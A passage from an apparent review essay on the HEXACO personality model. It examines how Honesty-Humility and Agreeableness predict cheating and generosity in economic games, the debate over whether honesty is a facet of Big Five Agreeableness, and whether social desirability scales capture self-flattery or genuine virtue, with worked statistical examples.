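For HEXACO Agreeableness, the type of game explained none of the variation. The correlation was highest for responders (.12), as the theory predicts, and no other trait in the analysis predicted their behaviour better. But it was almost as high for dictators (.11), who have nothing to forgive, and Thielmann and colleagues found very strong statistical support for a model in which the correlation is the same in every game. There is therefore good evidence for the theory's claim that Honesty-Humility predicts behaviour mainly when people can exploit others, but little evidence for its claim that HEXACO Agreeableness matters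 mainly when people can retaliate.

### Is the theory wrong about Agreeableness, or was the test too weak?

The same problem appears with measures outside the HEXACO questionnaire. Thielmann and colleagues also examined forgiveness, which should matter most when someone has behaved badly. But its highest correlation was in the dictator game, at .16, compared with .09 among responders. A measure of people's readiness to return favours had similar correlations in every game.

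Still, the analysis had limited power to test the prediction about retaliation. Fewer studies used games in which players respond to one another, and the analysis combined reactions to selfish and kind treatment, although forgiveness should matter only after selfish treatment. HEXACO Agreeableness predicted cooperation better in repeated social dilemmas, where players can punish earlier selfishness, than in single encounters. But only four samples involved repeated play, and none of the other eight traits showed such a difference, so this could be a chance finding.

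The overlap between the two HEXACO traits may also hide a difference. The correlations in the table are simple ones, which don't hold the other trait constant. Agreeable people may give more as dictators partly because they also tend to be high in Honesty-Humility. The usual formula for separating two overlapping predictors gives Agreeableness a weight of

(a − c × h) / (1 − c²)

Here a and h are the correlations of Agreeableness and Honesty-Humility with the behaviour, and c is the correlation between the two traits, which Lee and Ashton found to be .30 among students. For dictators, the weight is (.11 − .30 × .26) / (1 − .09), or about .04. For responders, it is (.12 − .30 × .02) / (1 − .09), or about .13. With these weights, Agreeableness looks more like a trait that matters when people can retaliate. This is only a rough calculation, because the correlations come from different samples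 and only some are corrected for measurement error, but it suggests that researchers should analyse the two traits together before they abandon this half of the theory.

Bartosch and Mischkowski used a different measure of reactive cooperation. After a public goods game, their participants stated how much they would contribute for each of 21 possible average contributions by the other players, from nothing to €2. The researchers measured conditional cooperation as how steeply each person's contribution rose with the others'. They expected it to be related mainly to HEXACO Agreeableness, but in two studies with 521 people in total, it was related to neither Agreeableness nor Honesty-Humility.

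This result does not clearly count against the theory, because conditional cooperation is not the same as forgiveness. A person who gives less when others give less is retaliating mildly, while a very forgiving person might contribute generously whatever the others do. People who always contribute everything also score zero on this measure, as do people who never contribute anything, so Honesty-Humility could affect how much people contribute without affecting their score.

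### What a correlation of .26 means in practice

Correlations of this size are of little use for predicting what any one person will do. Suppose that Honesty-Humility scores and dictators' gifts both follow a bell curve. With a correlation of .26, about 58 per cent of people in the upper half of Honesty-Humility would give more than the median amount, compared with about 42 per cent of people in the lower half. With the correlation of .12 between HEXACO Agreeableness and responders' behaviour, the equivalent figures would be about 54 and 46 per cent.

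The difference in money is also modest. If gifts out of €10 had a standard deviation of €2, someone who scored one standard deviation above average on Honesty-Humility would give about 50 cents more than someone with an average score.

A correlation of about .20 is nevertheless typical of research on personality and social behaviour. Most of these studies observed only one decision per person, which is a poor measure of how someone usually behaves, so no questionnaire could be expected to predict it very well. Even people's behaviour in two different games correlates at only about .40, according to research that Thielmann and colleagues cite.

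Averaging a person's behaviour over several games would make the link stronger. If behaviour in any two games correlates at .40, averaging six games multiplies a trait's correlation by √(6 / (1 + 5 × .40)), or about 1.41, so a correlation of .20 would rise to about .28. Small differences could also add up in everyday life, where people have many chances to take a little more than their share.

### Does real money matter?

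In some studies, participants only imagine the money. This could make the link with Honesty-Humility look stronger than it is, because someone who wants to appear good can claim to be honest on the questionnaire and then give away imaginary euros. If the link came mainly from people trying to appear good, it should shrink when being generous reduces what they are actually paid.

The link between Honesty-Humility and prosocial behaviour does not seem to depend on whether the payments are real. Thielmann and colleagues found no significant difference in the link between 36 samples with imaginary payments and 45 with real ones. The same was true of 25 of the 28 traits they tested in this way. The other three, narcissism, Machiavellianism (a manipulative and cynical style of dealing with people) and psychopathy, were more strongly related to selfishness when the money was imaginary.

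This is good evidence against the simplest version of the self-flattery explanation, but it doesn't rule out every version. Imaginary money might weaken the link because selfish people lose nothing by giving it away, and this could cancel out the effect of self-flattery. People might also give away real money to protect their self-image.

### Temptation or fear?

People can defect in a prisoner's dilemma because they are tempted to exploit a partner who cooperates, or because they fear that the partner will exploit them. So if people high in Honesty-Humility cooperate more, they may be less greedy or more trusting.

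The dictator game already suggests that trust isn't the whole explanation. A dictator has no reason to worry about what the recipient will do, yet the link with Honesty-Humility is strongest there. Another clue comes from a measure of how sharply the players' interests conflict:

K = (R − P) / (T − S)

R is what each player gets if both cooperate, and P is what each gets if both defect. T is what a player gets by defecting when the other cooperates, and S is what the cooperator gets. In the earlier example, K is (10 − 5) / (15 − 0), or 0.33. A lower value means a sharper conflict. If the lone defector received €20 instead of €15, K would fall to 0.25. Thielmann and colleagues found that Honesty-Humility predicted cooperation better when K was low. But a low K can reflect more temptation, more fear or both, so it can't show which of them matters.

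Hilbig, Kieslich and colleagues (2018), in *Lead us (not) into temptation*, separated the two motives by changing the order of the payoffs. Besides the prisoner's dilemma, they used two related games, chicken and stag hunt. The amounts below are illustrative, not the ones used in the experiment.

| Game | Both cooperate | Both defect | Defecting against a cooperator | Cooperating against a defector | Reason to defect |
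|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | €10 | €5 | €15 | €0 | Temptation and fear |
| Chicken | €10 | €0 | €15 | €5 | Temptation |
| Stag hunt | €15 | €5 | €10 | €0 | Fear |

In chicken, a player who expects the other to cooperate can gain €5 by defecting. A player who expects the other to defect does better by cooperating, which earns €5 instead of nothing, so fear of exploitation gives no reason to defect. In stag hunt, defecting against a cooperator loses €5, so there is no temptation to exploit the other player, and the only reason to defect is fear that the other player will.

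In both a reanalysis of earlier data and a new experiment, Honesty-Humility predicted cooperation in the games that involved temptation, but not when fear was the only reason to defect. This fits the idea that people high in the trait are reluctant to exploit others, and makes greater trust a less plausible explanation for their cooperation.

The result is also hard to explain by kindness alone. In the stag hunt example, a player who cooperates always helps the other player, raising their payoff from €0 to €15 if they cooperate too, or from €5 to €10 if they defect. If people high in Honesty-Humility were simply kinder, they should have cooperated more in this game too. However, the absence of a link is weaker evidence than a positive finding, because even selfish players have a good reason to cooperate in a stag hunt if they trust their partner. Differences in kindness may therefore have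 had little effect on their choices.

*Two sides of one coin* (Zettler, Hilbig and Heydasch, 2013) studied the prisoner's dilemma in three investigations and found that people high in Honesty-Humility were more likely to cooperate as long as it made some sense to do so.

### Concern for other people's outcomes

Social value orientation is the weight people give to others' outcomes compared with their own. Researchers measure it by asking people to choose between ways of dividing money, such as €8 each, or €10 for themselves and €4 for a stranger. Bartosch and Mischkowski report that earlier research linked this orientation to Honesty-Humility but not to HEXACO Agreeableness. They also cite evidence that people high in Honesty-Humility prefer equal outcomes, especially when an unequal division would favour themselves, as one would expect if they are reluctant to exploit others.

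In the meta-analysis, social value orientation predicted behaviour in much the same roles as Honesty-Humility did. Its correlation was .32 for dictators and .40 for trustees, but −.03 for responders. Across all the games it was .26, the highest of any trait. However, social value orientation has an advantage in this comparison because it is measured by having people divide money between themselves and a stranger, which is almost the same task as the dictator game. The Honesty-Humility questionnaire covers topics such as flattery, counterfeit money and luxury, so its correlation of .20 is less likely to result from similarity between the measure and the games.

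The comparison with Big Five Agreeableness is less clear. Its overall correlation with prosocial behaviour was .12, well below that of Honesty-Humility, but this varied by questionnaire. The correlation was .21 with the Big Five Aspects Scale, which divides Agreeableness into politeness and compassion, and between .08 and .12 with the others. At least one measure of Big Five Agreeableness therefore predicts behaviour in these games about as well as Honesty-Humility does. Thielmann and colleagues analysed each trait on its own, so their results can't show whether adding Honesty-Humility to that measure would improve the prediction.

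## Is Honesty-Humility only a part of Agreeableness?

Several Big Five researchers accept that people differ in honesty and modesty but see no need for a sixth dimension. In their view, the HEXACO model merely splits one broad trait, Agreeableness, into two. In 2020, the European Journal of Personality published Ashton and Lee's defence of the HEXACO model, along with replies from well-known supporters of the Big Five.

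People in this dispute often confuse two questions. The first is whether Honesty-Humility is a separate trait from Agreeableness or a part of it, and the second is whether it predicts behavior that kindness and good temper do not. Honesty-Humility could be a part of Agreeableness and still be the only part that predicts cheating. Similarly, arithmetic is a part of mathematics, but an arithmetic test may be better than a general mathematics test at predicting which shop assistants give the wrong change.

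### The case for one broad trait

Big Five researchers argue that honest, modest, compassionate and patient people all take other people's interests into account. If a single broad factor lies behind these qualities, people who have one should tend to have the others, and an honesty scale should be hard to separate from an Agreeableness scale.

Denissen and colleagues tried to add a separate Honesty-Humility scale to the Big Five Inventory–2, which two of them had developed. They expected to succeed but found it hard. They wrote 24 items about sincerity, modesty and greed, gave them to 800 volunteers, and kept the 12 that worked best. They then ran a factor analysis on the three new facets and the inventory's 15 existing ones.

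An eigenvalue measures how much variation a factor captures, with a single facet counting as 1. The first five factors had eigenvalues from 3.98 down to 1.48, but the sixth had only 0.92, so it captured less variation than a single facet. Sincerity and modesty mostly grouped with Agreeableness. When the researchers extracted a sixth factor anyway, only greed avoidance clearly belonged to it.

In a second study, the researchers looked for better material by having 349 people rate themselves on 200 adjectives taken from earlier work on honesty and from questionnaires about narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. They calculated each adjective's correlations with Agreeableness and with a broad honesty scale. Across the 200 adjectives, the two sets of values were almost perfectly correlated, at .96. When they used the HEXACO Honesty-Humility scale instead, only one word, "superior", was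 clearly related to honesty but not to Agreeableness.

The figure of .96 describes how closely the two traits match across the adjectives. People's scores on the two traits are much less closely related. The figure is also high partly because the list mixed flattering words with unflattering ones, and flattering words tend to correlate positively with any desirable trait.

In a third study, of about 400 people, Denissen and colleagues settled for a four-item honesty facet within Agreeableness. The facet fitted well, loading .72 on the Agreeableness factor, compared with .75 for compassion. They also point out that Ashton and Lee themselves allowed for this arrangement in 2001, when they wrote that researchers who insist on uncorrelated factors might see honesty as "a large and peripheral element of a very broad Agreeableness factor".

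### Two maps of the same data

Ordinary factor analysis derives factors from the data. In confirmatory factor analysis, the researcher first specifies which items reflect which factors, then checks how closely that model reproduces the observed correlations. This method can separate a facet from the measurement error in its items, and its results depend less on how many items each facet has.

The number of items covering each trait matters in this dispute. In *The Structure of Agreeableness*, Schimmack describes an exchange about 1,205 people's answers to 104 items. Lynam, Crowe, Vize and Miller argued in 2020 that no separate Honesty-Humility factor appeared in these data at any level of the hierarchy. Ashton and Lee replied that many items covered compassion but hardly any covered anger, so HEXACO Agreeableness was unlikely to emerge as a factor.

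Schimmack reanalysed the answers with confirmatory methods and identified nine facets, four of honesty and five of Agreeableness. The honesty facets all correlated above .38 with each other, as did the Agreeableness facets. The 20 correlations between an honesty facet and an Agreeableness facet were all positive, and 6 of them were above .38. A two-factor solution separated honesty from Agreeableness, but the two factors correlated at .41. Morality, the facet closest to honesty in the everyday sense, was related almost equally to both factors. Schimmack could not remove the effect of people rating themselves favourably on everything, which may have raised the correlation between the factors.

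He also analysed the HEXACO questionnaire itself, in *A Big-5 Model of the Hexaco-100 Items*. All four honesty facets correlated positively with all four HEXACO Agreeableness facets. Facets of the same trait were usually more closely related than facets of different traits, as the HEXACO model predicts. The three exceptions all involved modesty, which was closely related to gentleness and flexibility.

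Schimmack modelled Honesty-Humility and HEXACO Agreeableness as separate factors and found a correlation of .49 between them, so they share about 24 per cent of their variance. Lee and Ashton found a lower correlation of .30 between the two scales among students, partly because measurement error weakens correlations between scales. If both scales had a reliability of .80, a correlation of .49 between the factors would fall to about .39 between the scales.

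The model with five broad factors fitted the data about as well as the models with six. They all scored between .926 and .927 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit. But the five-factor model fitted this well only because Schimmack added a lower-level factor for what the honesty facets share beyond Agreeableness. This factor explained 45 per cent of the variance in greed avoidance, 30 per cent in fairness, 17 per cent in sincerity and 10 per cent in modesty.

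Both models therefore include an honesty factor and differ only in whether they treat it as a separate broad factor or as part of Agreeableness. Schimmack prefers placing it under Agreeableness, because the other broad factors are more independent of one another than it is of Agreeableness, but he calls the choice "relatively minor" and says his models do not settle the question. More data of this kind may not settle it either, because psychologists have no agreed rule for how weakly two factors must correlate to count as separate.

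### Two scales with one name

Ashton and Lee's main reply is that different questionnaires measure different things under the name "Big Five Agreeableness". The Big Five Inventory's version correlates only weakly with Honesty-Humility, while the long NEO questionnaire covers part of Honesty-Humility through facets called straightforwardness and modesty. Suppose one team uses the NEO scale and finds that Agreeableness predicts cheating, while another uses the Big Five Inventory and finds no link. Both results could be correct, because the teams measured different things. Psychologists use the term "jingle fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that two measures are the same because they share a name.

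Ashton and Lee argue that including honesty in a Big Five questionnaire does not make the sixth dimension unnecessary, because a scale of fixed breadth gains one kind of content by losing another. To show this, they compared how much of the variation in each set of scales the other set explained. For example, if the six HEXACO scales explained 60 per cent of the variation in the Big Five scales, and the Big Five scales explained 52 per cent of the variation in the HEXACO scales, the ratio would be 60 / 52, or 1.15. Multiplying by five gives 5.8, the number of Big Five scales that would hold as much information as the six HEXACO scales. A result near 5 would mean that the sixth scale is redundant, and a result of 6 would mean that it adds a full scale's worth of information.

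In one sample, the result was 5.74 for the Big Five Inventory and 5.69 for the NEO questionnaire. Including honesty barely narrowed the gap, because the NEO scales captured less of HEXACO Agreeableness and Emotionality. Ashton and Lee concede that adding any unrelated variable, even a random one, would raise the figure. Their case for treating honesty as a major dimension therefore still depends on the studies of adjectives. They disclose that they earn royalties from commercial use of their questionnaire.

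The wording of the items may partly explain why Denissen and colleagues reached a different conclusion. They wrote short descriptions of how people behave, such as "is cunning, tricks people", which are close to the opposite of respectfulness, a trait the Big Five Inventory–2 already counts as Agreeableness. They left out the fairness facet at first because its items mostly describe hypothetical crimes. But wording can't be the whole explanation. After correction for measurement error, their new scale correlated with the HEXACO Honesty-Humility scale at .70 in the first study and about .90 in the second, so the two scales measure much the same thing. A set of 20 adjectives about fairness was also more closely related to Agreeableness than to HEXACO Honesty-Humility.

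### Six Agreeableness scales against one honesty scale

Whether Honesty-Humility predicts behavior better than Agreeableness does is easier to test, because the answer does not depend on how traits are arranged in a hierarchy. Heck and colleagues had already found that Big Five Agreeableness was linked to cheating but did not improve the prediction once Honesty-Humility was in the model. Critics could still object that another Agreeableness scale might have predicted cheating better.

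Hilbig, Thielmann and Heck (2024), in *Filling in the missing pieces*, compared six measures of Big Five Agreeableness. They used data from 1,916 people who had two opportunities to lie for a reward, about five weeks apart, and they registered their hypotheses before analysing the data. Several, but not all, of the six scales predicted cheating. None improved the prediction once Honesty-Humility was in the model, but adding Honesty-Humility to any of the six scales did improve it.

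The mixed results for the six scales are what one would expect if they share a name but differ in content. The one-sided result of the comparison is more important, because two imperfect scales for the same trait should each add something to the other. Suppose that Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness scales both measured a single trait with a reliability of .80, and that this trait correlated at .30 with honest conduct. Each scale would then correlate at about .27 with conduct and at .80 with the other scale. By the formula for overlapping predictors used earlier for dictators and responders, each would receive a weight of

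(.27 − .80 × .27) / (1 − .80²) = .15

Hilbig and colleagues found that only one of the two scales, Honesty-Humility and Agreeableness, was useful. This is hard to explain if the scales are interchangeable measures of kindness, because both would then be useful.

However, their result does not show that Honesty-Humility lies outside Agreeableness. Suppose that Agreeableness is the average of five facets that correlate at .40 with one another, and that only one of them, morality, affects cheating. If morality correlates at .30 with honest conduct, each of the other facets will correlate with it at .12 because they overlap with morality. Agreeableness as a whole will correlate at about .22 with honest conduct, but it will add nothing once morality is in the model. A Big Five researcher can therefore accept every finding in the study and still classify honesty as a facet of Agreeableness. It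 would be harder for that researcher to argue that compassion, trust or good temper keeps people from cheating.

Hilbig and colleagues belong to the group that produced most of the earlier evidence on cheating, and their sample is probably the same 1,916 people Thielmann and colleagues used to study consistency over three years. Registering the hypotheses in advance made it harder to pick out favourable results, but a test by Big Five researchers in a new sample would be more convincing.

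### Politeness and compassion

The Big Five Aspects Scale, which did best among Big Five questionnaires in the meta-analysis of economic games, scores politeness and compassion separately. Politeness is respect and restraint toward other people (a sample item is "avoid imposing my will on others"), and compassion is emotional concern ("feel others' emotions"). If kindness explains why people share money with a stranger, compassion should predict how much they give.

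Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie tested this in four dictator-game studies with 798 people, reported in *Individual Differences in Good Manners Rather Than Compassion Predict Fair Allocations*. Participants in the first three studies divided imaginary money. In the fourth, they divided 10 Australian dollars in real money, using codes that hid their identity from both the recipient and the experimenter. The last three columns of the table show how strongly each trait correlated with the amount given.

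| Participants | Money | Average gift out of 10 | Politeness | Compassion | Honesty-Humility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 192 students | Imaginary | 4.03 | .20 | .14 | .30 |
| 212 online workers | Imaginary | 4.32 | .20 | .15 | .25 |
| 304 online workers | Imaginary | 4.57 | .17 | .19 | .20 |
| 90 people, mostly students | Real | 2.59 | .26 | .13 | .32 |

Polite people also tend to be compassionate, so Zhao and colleagues entered both traits into one model. In the four studies, the weights were .20, .25, .13 and .22 for politeness and −.01, .01, .09 and .06 for compassion. Only politeness made a statistically significant contribution.

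The contrast is clear in the first two studies but weak in the third, where weights of .13 and .09 are nearly the same. The fourth study has the most realistic design but only 90 participants. Zhao and colleagues warn that the difference between a significant result and a non-significant one may not itself be significant. They also point out that a dictator game gives participants little cause for compassion, because they know nothing about the recipient and have no reason to think he or she is in need. Compassion may well matter more when people decide whether to help someone in distress.

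Some Big Five researchers say that politeness already covers what Honesty-Humility measures. The two scales correlated at between .48 and .55 in these studies. Correcting the first study's figure of .50 for measurement error gives

.50 / √(.77 × .81) = .63

where .77 and .81 are the reliabilities of the two scales. They would therefore share about 40 per cent of their variance, which is a lot but far from all of it. In the same study, politeness was just as closely related to HEXACO Agreeableness, so it seems to combine a reluctance to exploit people with an even temper.

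Zhao and colleagues also made a comparison missing from the meta-analysis, and found that adding Honesty-Humility to politeness improved the prediction of giving in three of the four studies. This is weaker evidence than the cheating result, because measurement error alone could explain a gain in one direction. But it suggests that even the Big Five measure closest to Honesty-Humility doesn't capture everything that influences how people behave when they can take advantage of someone.

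### Giving that costs nothing

A player in the dictator game loses a dollar for every dollar they give away, so generous gifts may reflect either concern for the recipient or reluctance to profit at the recipient's expense. Zhao, Ferguson and Smillie (2016), in *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games*, separated the two by adding a "generosity game", where the player always receives $5 and chooses a whole-dollar amount from $0 to $10 for the other person, so giving more costs the player nothing.

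They ran two studies with 560 people in total. The 304 participants in the first study played for imaginary money and appear to be the same people as in the third dictator-game study, so only the 256 in the second study are new. Those 256 played for points worth 10 cents each. Everyone played three versions of both games: one with no previous interaction, one in which the other person had just made a choice that helped them, and one in which that person's choice had cost them money.

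Honesty-Humility predicted giving only when it cost the giver money. With real money, its correlations with the amount given were between .21 and .31 in the three dictator games and between −.08 and −.02 in the three generosity games. The first study showed the same pattern. People low in the trait kept more for themselves when they could, but they were as generous as anyone else when their own $5 was guaranteed. If high scorers were kinder in general, they should have given more in both kinds of game.

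The results for the other traits were less consistent. HEXACO Agreeableness predicted free gifts of imaginary money (correlations of .15 to .18) but not of real money. Zhao and colleagues conclude that politeness predicted generosity across all the games, but its correlations with free gifts were never above .07, so most of this effect must come from the dictator games. Once they held politeness constant, compassion was linked to slightly smaller free gifts of real money, although they had expected it to matter most when giving was free. This unexpected result may be due to chance.

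The studies provide little evidence about whether agreeable people are slower to retaliate. Participants gave more to someone who had helped them, at least in the dictator game, but they did not give significantly less to someone who had cost them money. Because there was almost no retaliation, no trait could have predicted it well.

A preference for equal shares could also explain why people high in Honesty-Humility were no more generous than others when giving was free. In the generosity game, the giver keeps a fixed $5, so someone who cares about both kindness and equality has a reason not to give the other person more than $5. Raising the giver's fixed share to $10 would test this explanation, because every extra dollar for the other person would then be kinder and also make the shares more equal. If people high in Honesty-Humility still gave no more than others, the trait would look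 even less like kindness.

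## Do high scorers only describe themselves flatteringly?

Honesty-Humility scores predict cheating, so many of the people who cheat must have described themselves less favourably beforehand. It is unclear why they would, since a person who would lie for five euros might also lie on a questionnaire about honesty. It is also unclear whether high scores still contain enough self-flattery to explain part of the link between scores and cheating.

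### Why dishonest people admit it

The simplest explanation is that people who deceive for gain have little motive to fake their answers, because in most personality research nobody hires, pays or punishes participants for what they answer. Some of them may also see nothing to hide. Someone who believes he deserves more respect than the average person probably doesn't think this belief reflects badly on him.

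Some people will fake their answers anyway, but this would usually hide a real link instead of creating a false one. Suppose that dishonest people would score 0.8 standard deviations below honest people if everyone answered truthfully. If a share f of the dishonest people answer exactly as honest people do, the gap that researchers see is

(1 − f) × 0.8

If a quarter of dishonest people fake their answers, the gap falls to 0.6, and if all of them do, it disappears. It reverses only if they claim more virtue than honest people do.

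Exaggeration doesn't weaken predictions from self-ratings if everyone exaggerates equally, because adding half a point to every score leaves people in the same order. But Luan and colleagues (2019) point out that some people flatter themselves while others run themselves down, which does weaken predictions. If the exaggeration is unrelated to people's real honesty and varies half as much as honesty does, a correlation of .30 between honesty and conduct falls to .30 / √(1 + 0.5²), or about .27, when honesty is self-rated.

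Self-flattery can produce a false link between high scores and less cheating only if the people who exaggerate most also cheat least, which they might do to protect their good opinion of themselves.

Having something to gain seems to affect how flatteringly people describe themselves more than feeling that their answers are private does. Army officer trainees gave more flattering answers when they applied for their programme than they did three years later, according to *Substance and style in socially desirable responding*. *Socially Desirable Responding in Web-Based Questionnaires*, which pooled comparisons of computerised and paper questionnaires, found almost no difference (0.01) in how flatteringly people answered the two. This is a weak test of privacy, though, because people may trust an anonymous paper questionnaire as much as a computerised one.

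### How an impression management scale works

Psychologists have tried since the 1950s to measure self-flattery directly, with questionnaires called social desirability scales or lie scales. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2021) explain in *Are social desirability scales desirable?* that the items describe admirable but very rare behaviour, on the principle that a person who claims a lot of it is probably lying. Researchers have used high scores to discount or adjust people's other answers, and practitioners have used the scales in hiring and in assessing prisoners.

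A common example is the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, which has 40 items and yields two scores. The impression management score is meant to measure deliberate attempts to look good to others. One of its items is about always obeying the law, even when getting caught is unlikely, and another is about never gossiping. The self-deceptive enhancement score is meant to measure flattering beliefs that people sincerely hold about themselves.

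The reasoning depends on how rare the virtue is. Suppose that 20 in every 100 people always obey the law and say so, and that 10 per cent of the other 80 falsely claim the same. Then 28 people agree with the item, and 71 per cent of them are telling the truth. If only 2 in 100 people always obey the law and 10 per cent of the rest falsely claim to, about 12 people agree and only 2 of them are truthful. Agreeing with the item is therefore good evidence of honesty in the first population but of lying in the second, and researchers can't tell from the questionnaire alone which population they are studying.

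The item about obeying the law is also very similar to the Honesty-Humility item about using counterfeit money if sure of getting away with it. A person who rejects crime in both answers is scored as more honest on one questionnaire and as possibly lying on the other. A high correlation between the two scales therefore can't show whether high scorers are honest or merely say they are.

### A lie about oneself, or a true report?

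A high score may reflect what psychologists call "style", a habit of answering too favourably, or "substance", meaning that the person behaves better than most people and reports it accurately.

One way to test whether high scorers only describe themselves flatteringly is to ask people who know them. De Vries, Zettler and Hilbig (2014), in *Rethinking Trait Conceptions of Social Desirability Scales*, studied 1,106 students and people who knew them well, such as friends, relatives and partners. The students' own scores correlated with the scores these people gave them at .45 for impression management and .34 for self-deceptive enhancement. If high scorers were only lying to the researcher, their friends would have no reason to rate them similarly.

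Honesty-Humility predicted impression management far better than any other HEXACO trait did, in both the students' ratings and the others' ratings. Conscientiousness and Agreeableness were also related to impression management. So the impression management scale, which was designed to detect liars, seems to largely measure Honesty-Humility, the trait that makes people reluctant to deceive.

The agreement between self-ratings and friends' ratings is not conclusive, because friends can be biased too. If all friends were equally generous, their generosity would not produce a correlation. But people who boast may choose friends who admire them, or persuade their friends to believe their boasts, and then part of the .45 correlation would reflect shared flattery.

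Behavior is a better test. In *Dishonest responding or true virtue?* (2015), Zettler and colleagues gave people an impression management scale when nothing depended on their answers, and an anonymous cheating task with real money. People who scored low on the scale cheated more. If high scorers were only describing themselves flatteringly, there would be no reason to expect this result, and if they were habitual liars, they should have been the ones who cheated more.

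An experiment by Müller and Moshagen, which Lanz and colleagues summarise, had a more mixed result. Its 460 participants played the dictator game for imaginary money and for real money. Those with higher impression management scores differed more in how much they gave in the two versions, which suggests that part of their generosity was for show. But they were also less likely to lie in a cheating task, so the scale appeared to measure both self-flattery and honesty.

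### When the link with conduct disappears

However, in a much larger study of 1,916 people, Hilbig and colleagues found that scores on impression management and lie scales were unrelated to cheating. This counts against both readings, because high scorers should have cheated more if the scales detected liars and less if they measured virtue.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain why higher impression management scores didn't predict less cheating. Suppose an impression management scale correlates at .50 with Honesty-Humility and is related to cheating only through this overlap. In the pooled cheating studies, Honesty-Humility had an odds ratio of 0.53, whose natural logarithm is −0.63. Half of that is −0.32, which corresponds to an odds ratio of about 0.73 for impression management. A study of nearly two thousand people, each with two chances to lie, should usually detect an effect of that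 size.

The result could arise if some high scorers are unusually honest and others describe themselves flatteringly but cheat a little more than average, because the two groups' effects would cancel out. The balance between the groups could also differ between samples, which would explain why the 2015 study found a link and the later one did not. But this is a guess made after the fact, and the 2015 study may have overestimated the link.

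Lanz and colleagues also found almost no link between social desirability scores and prosocial behaviour in economic games. They pooled 41 samples with 8,980 people who had completed a social desirability scale and played a game such as the dictator game or the prisoner's dilemma. The correlation was .04. In the six samples with separate scores for impression management (2,429 people), those scores had a correlation of .07 with prosocial behaviour, still well below the .20 for Honesty-Humility.

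They argue that the style reading predicts a negative correlation, because flatterers claim more virtue than they show. But it predicts one only if flatterers are more selfish than other people. If generous and selfish people are equally likely to exaggerate, high scorers will be as generous as low scorers on average, and the correlation will be zero. A correlation of .04 therefore counts against the idea that high scorers are worse than average, but it is what one would expect if the scales mostly measured flattery unrelated to conduct.

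The results for real and imaginary money give some support to this version of the style reading. The correlation was .07 with imaginary money and .02 with real money, a statistically significant difference. One would expect this if some people are generous only when it costs them nothing. The link between Honesty-Humility and generosity did not weaken significantly when the money was real.

Anonymity made no clear difference. Participants are usually harder to identify online than in a laboratory, so self-flattery should have had more influence in the laboratory. The correlations were .02 online and .04 offline. Most of these samples came from studies with other aims, and no scale had more than 13 samples, so small differences could have gone undetected.

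### What remains of each reading

Social desirability scales appear to pick up both some exaggeration and real differences in character. *A Meta-Analytic Multitrait Multirater Separation of Substance and Style in Social Desirability Scales* (Connelly and Chang, 2016) pooled studies in which people and their acquaintances rated the same traits, and treated whatever appeared only in the self-ratings as a sign of distorted self-description. Social desirability scores reflected this distortion to some extent, but they depended more on Conscientiousness, Emotional Stability and Agreeableness.

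The list covers broad Big Five traits, so the analysis can't show how much of the substance is honesty in particular. Uziel offered a rival account of the substance in *Rethinking Social Desirability Scales*, a 2010 review, where he argued that impression management scales measure self-control in social settings. On this view, high scorers follow the rules and watch what they say because they regulate themselves well around other people, not because they crave approval. The review found that evidence on well-being, health and job performance mostly fits this picture of a well-adjusted person. *Impression management in daily life* (2023) tested the idea by questioning people repeatedly as they went about their days, and high scorers reported more self-control with other people than alone.

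Self-control around other people might help explain why the scales predict behavior so poorly in cheating tasks, where nobody is watching. A person who never gossips or swears in front of colleagues may still misreport the result of a coin toss.

*Substantive individual differences in social desirability* (Perinelli, 2026) followed 2,648 people in the Netherlands who answered the same ten yes-or-no social desirability items every year from 2019 to 2024. Average scores rose over the six years, but people largely kept their position relative to one another, as they do on ordinary personality traits. The scores were also related to the Big Five traits, and changes in them were related to job satisfaction. Perinelli takes these results as support for the substance reading. The stability shows that the scores don't reflect only a passing mood or a reaction to one survey, but a habit of flattering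 oneself could also last for years.

### Why correcting for flattery can remove real honesty

Researchers often deal with self-flattery by measuring it and removing it statistically. To test whether Honesty-Humility predicts conduct independently of self-flattery, they hold scores on an impression management scale constant, in effect comparing people with the same score. This works if the scale measures only flattery, but if it also measures honesty, the comparison removes some of the trait under study.

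The standard formula for a correlation with a third variable held constant shows how large the loss can be. If H is Honesty-Humility, B is honest behaviour and I is impression management, the corrected correlation is

(r_HB − r_HI × r_IB) / √((1 − r_HI²)(1 − r_IB²))

Suppose that nobody flatters themselves at all. Both questionnaires measure real honesty with some random error, so that the Honesty-Humility scale correlates at .80 with it, the impression management scale at .60 and behaviour at .35. Multiplying these figures in pairs gives .28 for r_HB, .48 for r_HI and .21 for r_IB. The formula then gives

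(.28 − .48 × .21) / √((1 − .48²)(1 − .21²)) = .21

The link falls from .28 to .21. A researcher who trusted the scale would conclude that flattery explained a quarter of the link, although the example contains no flattery.

McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, found evidence of this problem in real ratings. They had 215 people aged 27 to 89 describe their own personalities, and had their husbands and wives rate them as a check. Then they "corrected" the self-descriptions with two widely used social desirability scales. If the correction had removed distortion, the self-descriptions should have moved closer to the spouses' ratings, but in most cases they moved further away. The study covered neuroticism, extraversion and openness. The risk is greater for honesty, because so many impression management items are about honest behaviour.

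If impression management is unrelated to cheating, as Hilbig and colleagues found, r_IB is zero and the corrected correlation in the example becomes .28 / √(1 − .48²), or about .32. Controlling for impression management then slightly strengthens the link between Honesty-Humility and conduct, because it removes a part of the Honesty-Humility score that is unrelated to conduct.

This is also a good reason to doubt that the link between Honesty-Humility and cheating comes from a wish to look good. That wish would have to both raise Honesty-Humility scores and make people cheat less. People who score higher on impression management scales do tend to score higher on Honesty-Humility, but in the largest test they did not cheat less. If these scales measure self-flattery poorly, however, a form of it that they miss could still produce the link.

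### What other people see

Ratings by acquaintances avoid this problem because the person who might cheat does not fill in the questionnaire. Friends also tend to be too kind, but Luan and colleagues cite research showing that friends inflate their ratings by more similar amounts than people do when rating themselves, so their ratings distort the ranking of individuals less. Luan and colleagues also describe a theory that others' ratings should be especially useful for traits that people strongly want, or don't want, to have, and honesty is clearly such a trait.

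Cheating is hard for friends to observe, though, because successful cheaters hide it. Lanz and colleagues warn that informants may judge honesty less accurately than other traits, citing "Seeing is Knowing", a 2017 study by Thielmann, Zimmermann, Leising and Hilbig.

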